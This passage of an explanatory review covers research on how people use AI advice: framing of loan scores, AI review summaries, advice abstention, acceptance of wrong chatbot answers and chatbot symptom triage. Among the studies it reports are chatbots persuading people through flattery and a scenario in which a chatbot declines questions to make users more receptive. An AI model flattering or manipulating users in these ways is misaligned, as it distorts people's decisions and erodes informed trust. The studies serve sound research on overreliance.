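The 50% cut-off suited this experiment because specialists earned the same bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly rejecting one. The other two cut-offs gave results close to those without AI, so a simpler message was not enough by itself to improve decisions. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off than with the full score.

At the end, 69 of the specialists chose the full score for further decisions, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no message still wanted the full score. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist the format that suited them would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a follow-up experiment to test this.

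### Putting the AI summary first

Online shops often show an AI-written summary above customers' reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether its position matters. In their experiment, 278 US adults considered buying a camera, a dog lead, a baby's changing table and bin bags for a friend. They read each product's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product on a 5-point scale.

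The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make positive and negative versions that covered the same features. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how far each version moved people's opinion of a product in the direction of the summary, starting from an average rating.

| AI summary | Shown before reviews | Shown after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
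| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A summary had roughly twice as much influence when it came first. Customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

People also underestimated the summary's influence. They usually ranked the reviews as more helpful, but in about 28% of cases the summary had moved their opinion more than the reviews they ranked above it. They made the opposite error in only about 5%. Someone who distrusts AI summaries may therefore see no need to guard against them.

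All participants saw both the summary and the reviews, so they could check one against the other, unlike a shopper who reads only the summary at the top of the page. On the other hand, real summaries are usually more balanced than the edited ones, and people may think harder when spending their own money. The experiment had no right answers, so it shows that placement changes opinions but not whether it makes them worse.

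### A system that sometimes stays silent

McLaughlin and Spiess's case for withholding a score depends on people responding sensibly when they don't get one. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how withholding advice affects people's response to later advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering each question before and after seeing an AI's response. For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group learned that it would give advice only when likely to be useful, and in two of the first six decisions it replied "No advice available."

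Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise most highly, 53.3% of those whose AI had sometimes given no advice switched to its recommendation, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, sometimes giving no advice seemed to reduce acceptance from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

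The self-rated experts who always received advice gradually stopped accepting it, even when their own answer was wrong. Occasionally withholding advice prevented this decline, but did not make the experts more willing to take advice than they had been at the start. They found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but this explained only a small part of the effect on acceptance, about 2.3 percentage points.

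People's confidence in their expertise predicted how they responded to silence, but the accuracy of their initial answers did not. In an exploratory analysis, silence also improved the final accuracy of self-rated experts relative to other participants.

The AI in this experiment always gave sound advice, and the researchers withheld it at random. Silence therefore carried no information about when the AI was reliable, although the instructions suggested that it did. This design isolated how people react to silence, but it also points to the risk that a company could make confident customers more receptive to its chatbot's advice by having the chatbot decline a few questions, without improving any of its answers.

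### When a chosen framing helps

Many of these designs work by making people more likely to follow advice, which helps only if the advice is better than what they would have decided without it. The loan specialists gained because the AI's advice was better than their own judgment. In Dane County, following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than the commissioner made, so a more forceful recommendation would probably have done harm.

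People who have information the system lacks may need encouragement to disagree with it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, by contrast, specialists did better when the message made the AI harder to overrule. The results may differ because those specialists had only a short form that the AI had already processed, while a loan officer at work may have information about a borrower that the AI lacks.

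A cut-off also has to reflect what the person who bears the consequences of the decision could gain or lose. If a default costs a small lender four times as much as a good loan earns, the lender should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If its software reports only whether each applicant's chance is above 50%, the lender will tend to approve loans that lose money on average, even if every report is true.

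The company that supplies the software may have reason to choose a cut-off that suits itself. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a provider that shares the cost of mistakes with the person it advises. That person can pay to review a case more closely. The provider does best by grouping scores according to whether they will prompt a review. One group can then include cases on both sides of the point where the best immediate decision changes. A person who sees only the group, and not the original score, cannot tell which side a case is on.

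## Following wrong answers from an AI system

In several of the experiments on wording, the AI's advice was good and people did worse by ignoring it. To test whether people notice bad advice, several teams in 2026 deliberately gave them some, using questions with known right answers so that it was clear when a person should have disagreed with the AI.

### Six questions the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the model nearly always made up a wrong answer.

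In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment the researchers showed people wrong answers it had given earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

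| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers that people would otherwise have given. It also made them much more confident. In the third experiment, the only one in which participants rated their confidence, the average on a 100-point scale was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 38 and 74.

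Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, paid participants without AI answered 59% of the questions, got about 46% of those right and lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI answered 92%, got about 17% of those right and lost about 36 cents.

Payment helped people who had access to AI. In the fourth experiment, they asked for its answer 4.5 times on average instead of 5.3, and in all three experiments they got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right. But they still rarely said "I don't know". Payment had a similar, small effect on declining to answer with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. Larger sums, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have a larger effect.

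### What a test with only wrong answers can show

When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may be learning from its answers. Choosing questions that the AI got wrong rules out this explanation, because participants could not have learned the correct answers from it.

However, participants had no obvious way to know how unreliable the AI was on these questions. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly might reasonably expect it to do so again. Marcoccia and colleagues treat the result as evidence that people defer to a fluent answer, but some participants may have been relying sensibly on their past experience with chatbots.

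The experiments also cannot show whether AI makes people's answers worse overall, since that depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. People using models like these would often improve their answers by replacing "I don't know" with the AI's answer. Nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

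### Asking an AI that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) mixed right and wrong advice. Their 1,372 participants answered seven questions that each tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People with AI were also more confident in their answers overall than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of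 the AI's answers were wrong.

These results make it possible to estimate how accurate the AI would have to be to help on average. Let N be people's accuracy without AI, R their accuracy when the AI is right, and W their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right a share a of the time, people with access to it will have an average accuracy of aR + (1 − a)W. This equals N when

a = (N − W) / (R − W).

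The last column of the table gives this break-even point. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

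In the first experiment, an AI that was right only half the time would still have improved people's accuracy slightly, because people did badly on these questions without AI. With payment and feedback, the AI would have needed to be more accurate to help, because people did much better without it and its mistakes therefore lowered their accuracy more. These figures are rough because they assume that people would use a better or worse AI in the same way, and because the third experiment measured accuracy without AI from only one question per person.

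Payment and feedback also made people more selective. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without either, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, but accuracy remained much higher when the AI was right.

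Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong answers "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But they classified a response as surrender whenever someone consulted the AI and followed its wrong answer, so a person who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that people followed wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they did so with little scrutiny.

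People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 295 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart when they believed the guidance came from AI, but trust in humans made no difference among those who believed it came from humans.

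### Learning from an AI's mistakes

A person who uses the same chatbot every day has many chances to discover its weaknesses. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from this experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, one version of the chatbot always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on the chatbot.

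When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had made four right arguments in a row persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had made four wrong arguments persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Feedback mainly lowered trust in the bad chatbot. People relied on the chatbot heavily from the start and became more cautious only when they saw that it had been wrong. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, seeing how the more accurate statistical model performed made people less willing to use it.

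Surprisingly, the chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for a wrong one only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition", were the best at resisting persuasion.

The first experiment used 123 students. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about, and people may be harder to persuade about subjects they know well. But the feedback was faster and clearer than most people get in everyday life. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and will never know how the alternative would have turned out.

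### Preferring human advice but following AI

In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Other researchers have found that people underestimate how much they will rely on AI. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. A company whose staff say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI should therefore not assume that they will check the AI's output carefully.

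In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of participants choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

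### Rejecting right answers

People also reject good advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who consulted the AI rejected between 7% and 20% of its right answers when they had no time limit, payment or feedback. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people relied too little on an AI when it confidently accused someone.

A common reason people rely too little on investment advice is that good advice can still lose money. If an adviser recommends a broad share fund and the market falls the following month, the loss is weak evidence against the recommendation, which may still be the best choice over 20 years. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people favoured the AI's advice less strongly after they saw how their investments were doing, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. Feedback therefore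 helps people most when it shows whether the advice was right, as it did in the quiz questions, and can mislead them when luck strongly affects the outcome.

Both kinds of error help explain why people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone in the 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned in the first section. People still did better with AI than without it. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, perhaps because people who know a subject well can tell which advice to ignore.

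That meta-analysis covers studies from before mid-2023, and most of the systems in them were much less capable than current chatbots, so it is now a historical baseline. The later experiments show that an average benefit can include large losses when the AI is wrong, but they do not overturn the meta-analysis.

### How much evidence people require

Advice can change which mistakes people make even when overall accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this with word puzzles in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The researchers generated the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4 and adjusted them to be right 70% of the time.

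Benk and Miller analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence they need before saying yes. For example, two airport security officers might be equally good at recognising weapons on a scanner, but one searches a bag at the slightest suspicion while the other does so only when fairly sure. The first will find more weapons and also search more harmless bags.

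The theory uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often a person says yes when the right answer is yes. The false alarm rate, F, is how often they say yes when it is no. A function called Z converts each rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

and the threshold for saying yes is

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

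A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the cases apart. A positive c means they are cautious about saying yes, and a negative c means they say yes readily. In this invented example, two people each judge 100 sets with a theme and 100 without one.

| Person | Real themes found | False themes accepted | Right out of 200 | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 23 | 137 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
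| Lenient | 77 | 40 | 137 | 0.99 | −0.24 |

Both people get 137 right, but the lenient person accepts 17 more false themes. If the task were to identify suspects, the lenient person would accuse 17 more innocent people.

Some of Benk and Miller's participants received a recommendation, with or without extra information. Others used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which helped them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but did not recommend an answer. The table compares each group's threshold with that of people who had no AI.

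| Support | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a simple recommendation, with no measured gain in accuracy.

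A lower threshold can be an improvement. The statistical model's baseline was strongly cautious, at 1.16, so people may have been missing many real themes that a recommendation could have helped them find. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a real theme compared with accepting a false one. The hypothesis-driven design may also affect the threshold, but too slightly to reach significance in a study of this size.

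Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it but had similar thresholds. However, all the participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to a forensic analyst with 20 years' experience.

### Explanations and answering first

In Benk and Miller's experiment, the version with explanations lowered the threshold most and did not improve accuracy. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound well supported. It is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. A reader can look up a contract clause that a chatbot cites, but has little to verify if the chatbot only describes its general reasoning. Benk and Miller cite a 2022 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that found explanations can reduce over-reliance, so the effect seems to depend on the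 task and the type of explanation.

Another approach is "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer. Benk and Miller also cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with just showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the most effective designs.

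An AI system can still sway people who have already answered a question themselves. All of Jones and colleagues' participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it before they talked to the chatbot, and it still changed many of their minds. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so we cannot tell how much answering first helped.

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer a question both before and after they see the AI's advice. If answering first makes people more resistant to the advice, these experiments underestimate over-reliance in everyday life, where people often ask a chatbot before they have formed an opinion.

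### Skill after the AI is gone

Following an AI can also affect how well people decide later without it. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) had people solve a series of logic puzzles and told them throughout how they were doing. One group saw a machine learning system's predictions for the first half of the puzzles, then lost access to the system without warning. The other group solved the same puzzles without help.

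Once the system was no longer available, people who had used it did worse than those who had practised alone. The more blindly they had trusted its predictions, the more their performance dropped. An employer who measured performance only while people had the system would have missed this problem.

Bauer and colleagues point out that machine learning systems are especially likely to need replacing or retraining, because a change in the world can make the patterns in their training data outdated. For example, a model that predicts demand for flights might have become useless when a pandemic began. The company would need staff to make forecasts themselves until it had enough new data to retrain the model, but staff who had always relied on the model might never have learned how.

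The experiment shows that people can fail to learn a new skill. Experienced workers may also lose one they already have. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the inside of the body. The study suggests that doctors who repeatedly rely on an AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. Earlier research found that accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to their accounting software.

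The evidence on older decision aids is mixed. Bauer and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which a system that gave people access to expert knowledge improved their performance without preventing them from learning. That system explained how to do the task, whereas the machine learning system gave predictions without reasons. Losing a skill is not always harmful either. Few people need to do long division by hand, because they can almost always find a calculator.

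### An assistant that decides how to help

A system could adjust its help to each person instead of always showing an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos developed one that uses reinforcement learning, a general method that developers also use to train chatbots. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes how it works.

Before each decision, the system considers three things:

- its current estimate of the person's skill at the task
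- the person's need for cognition, measured by a questionnaire
- how confident the AI model is in its own answer

The system then chooses whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer altogether. Training favours the choices that most improve either the accuracy of the person's decisions or how much the person learns about the task, depending on the specified objective.

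The best choice can depend on whether the developer wants people to make better decisions with the system's help or learn to make better decisions alone. In an invented example, someone gets 60% of decisions right alone. With a full recommendation each time, they get 8 of the next 10 right but learn nothing. With a partial explanation each time, they get only 7 right but can then get 75% right alone.

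| Help with the first 10 | First 10 right | Next 10 right, without AI | Next 10 right, with full recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recommendations | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Partial explanations | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |

If the person will have to work without AI later, partial explanations give a better total, 14.5 against 14. If full recommendations will always be available and the person simply follows them, using them from the start gives a better total, 16 against 15. A system that optimises for accuracy on the current decision would choose full recommendations in both cases.

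The researchers tested the system in two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants read about fictitious patients and chose a suitable form of exercise for each, such as Pilates or weightlifting. In both experiments, people helped by the accuracy version made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than either people or the AI working alone, which most human-AI combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis did not.

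Learning was harder to improve than accuracy. The paper reports that people who used the version designed for learning improved significantly only some of the time. One possible reason is that help affects accuracy at once, while learning builds up over many decisions, so the system has less information about which kinds of help improve learning.

The results came from members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so they do not show that the system would help an experienced doctor. A hospital would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up on today's patients so that its doctors could learn. Medical schools already face a similar choice when they let trainees treat patients under supervision.

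### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and courts, as well as AI in some medical devices. A general chatbot that answers questions about films would not normally count.

The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The people who oversee a system must be able to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training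 and authority.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and courts, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028.

Knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. Warnings about sycophancy, for example, made people trust a chatbot less but did not reduce its influence on them. Human involvement can also reassure customers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, concludes that much of the benefit of a human adviser came from making the advice more emotionally appealing.

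The experiments with quiz questions suggest that overseers also need to find out when the system has been wrong. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, but it could include some old applications with known outcomes among the new ones and tell staff each time they follow the software's recommendation to approve a bad loan.

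## Judging one's own symptoms with a chatbot

Someone with a new symptom has to decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. A chatbot that could give the right answer may still fail to help, because the user has to supply the relevant facts and then recognise the good advice in the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make this decision with a chatbot's help. It cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

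### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the researchers, mostly based at the University of Oxford, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors had drafted ten scenarios, covering conditions from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

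Participants chose one of five levels of care: treating themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and naming any of these counted as correct.

Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. A comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports the comparison group's scores.

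| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Comparison group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot were significantly worse than the comparison group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. People who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the comparison group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

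The models were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency. They chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, so even someone who followed them exactly would often have sought the wrong level of care. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham suggests this is because developers train models mainly on textbooks and case reports, which contain little of the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

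### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions each model had mentioned. A relevant condition appeared in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. When given the whole scenario, the models had named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The rate was therefore roughly 26 percentage points lower in the conversations, and at least another 34 points lower in people's final answers.

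Part of the first loss arose because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the chatbot. One person given the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

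The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, they focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

The second loss happened because users had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, which is a more sensible test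 than how confident the chatbot seems.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises one scenario in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. He also has a stiff neck, and light hurts his eyes. The headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

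The Star reproduces what two participants wrote to GPT-4o. The first described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light, but did not say how the headache had started. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, water and painkillers. The second wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", mentioned the same other symptoms and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

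The first participant knew how the headache had begun but had no way to tell that this was crucial. GPT-4o did not ask about it, and its reply seemed complete, so the participant had no obvious reason to mention it. Someone who followed that advice at home could have gone to bed with bleeding around the brain. The omission does not fully excuse the reply, though, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis.

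The word "suddenly" probably made the difference, but two conversations are not enough to prove it. Language models can give different answers to the same message, as GPT-5.2 did with questions about investments. Researchers would have to send each message many times to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

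An exam question gives the important facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers. The model doesn't have to find out what is missing, and nobody has to act on its reply. In the trial, most of the right answers were lost at these two steps.

The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate patients, which should come closer to real use. It described each scenario in everyday language, consulted one of the three models and then answered the two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human participants. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

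Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. When the simulated score for level of care was 10 percentage points higher, the human score was about 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions had no measurable relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. A better simulation might predict human scores more accurately, but this one would have given a developer false reassurance.

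A rough calculation shows how little a developer could gain by improving only the answers to complete questions. The best result for people using a chatbot breaks down as

0.949 × 0.723 × 0.503 ≈ 0.345.

The first number is the models' accuracy when given the whole scenario. The second is the proportion of that accuracy that remained in real conversations (68.6 ÷ 94.9), and the third is the proportion that then remained in people's final answers (34.5 ÷ 68.6). A perfect model would raise the first number to 1 but the result to only 36%. If people kept 80% of the right suggestions, the result would be 55%, better than the comparison group's, with no improvement in the model's medical knowledge.

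The calculation assumes that each number can change without affecting the others, but a more capable model might also ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. The calculation also applies only to naming conditions. The models were often wrong about the level of care needed, so more accurate advice could directly help people with that decision.

### Objections to the trial

The most obvious objection is that the models tested were from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had retired the version tested and that its newer models answer health questions much better. According to OpenAI's figures, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt whether the people using them will also do better.

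The participants were also not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. Real patients can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, such as whether pressing on the stomach hurts, and have more reason to keep asking. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no written summary to copy from. The trial cannot show which of these differences matters more.

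The trial compared chatbots with the other sources people would normally use, so it does not show that a chatbot is worse than using no source at all. This is the more useful comparison for someone who already has a search engine, but it would be harder to repeat now that search engines often put AI-written answers at the top of the page. The scenarios covered common conditions that participants might recognise, and a chatbot could be more useful for a rare disease.

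Medical training may not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

### Chatbots that ask questions first

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether replies from recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models include such questions. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying as the patient reveals more. In one case, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The patient later mentions that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

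Each of the three models handled each case once, giving 12 conversations. In 9 of them, the model's first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added an instruction to ask first about the facts most likely to change the urgency, none of the 12 first replies recommended home care.

Asking more questions did not ensure that the models asked the right ones. Without the instruction, 8 of the 12 first replies contained at least three questions relevant to urgency, but none of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. With the instruction, only one did. A patient too unwell to read to the end of a long message might never have mentioned the diabetes. The patients followed scripts or were simulated, so the study shows how the models behave but not what people would decide.

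In a German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care for cases based on real patients' descriptions. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks structured questions about symptoms, and chose again.

| Advice from | Correct before | Correct after |
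|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada was right on 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so people obtained about two-thirds of the improvement they could have gained by always following it. But the researchers entered the symptoms themselves, and participants saw only the final advice. The trial shows that people can use good advice once they have it, but not whether they would have answered Ada's questions well. It took place in March 2024, so it can't be used to judge current versions of ChatGPT. Ada was also among the best apps of its kind. The average accuracy of such apps ranged from 26% to 88% across the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*.

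*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a Google chatbot tested with people who had real health concerns. It asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary version. Users found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), a later Google trial with 802 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with one that gathered background information and then helped people prepare questions for their doctor. Both used the same model. The structured version fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the plain chatbot's. But clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings, so a developer who relied on users' approval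 could miss what clinicians would notice.

### Newer models and real patients

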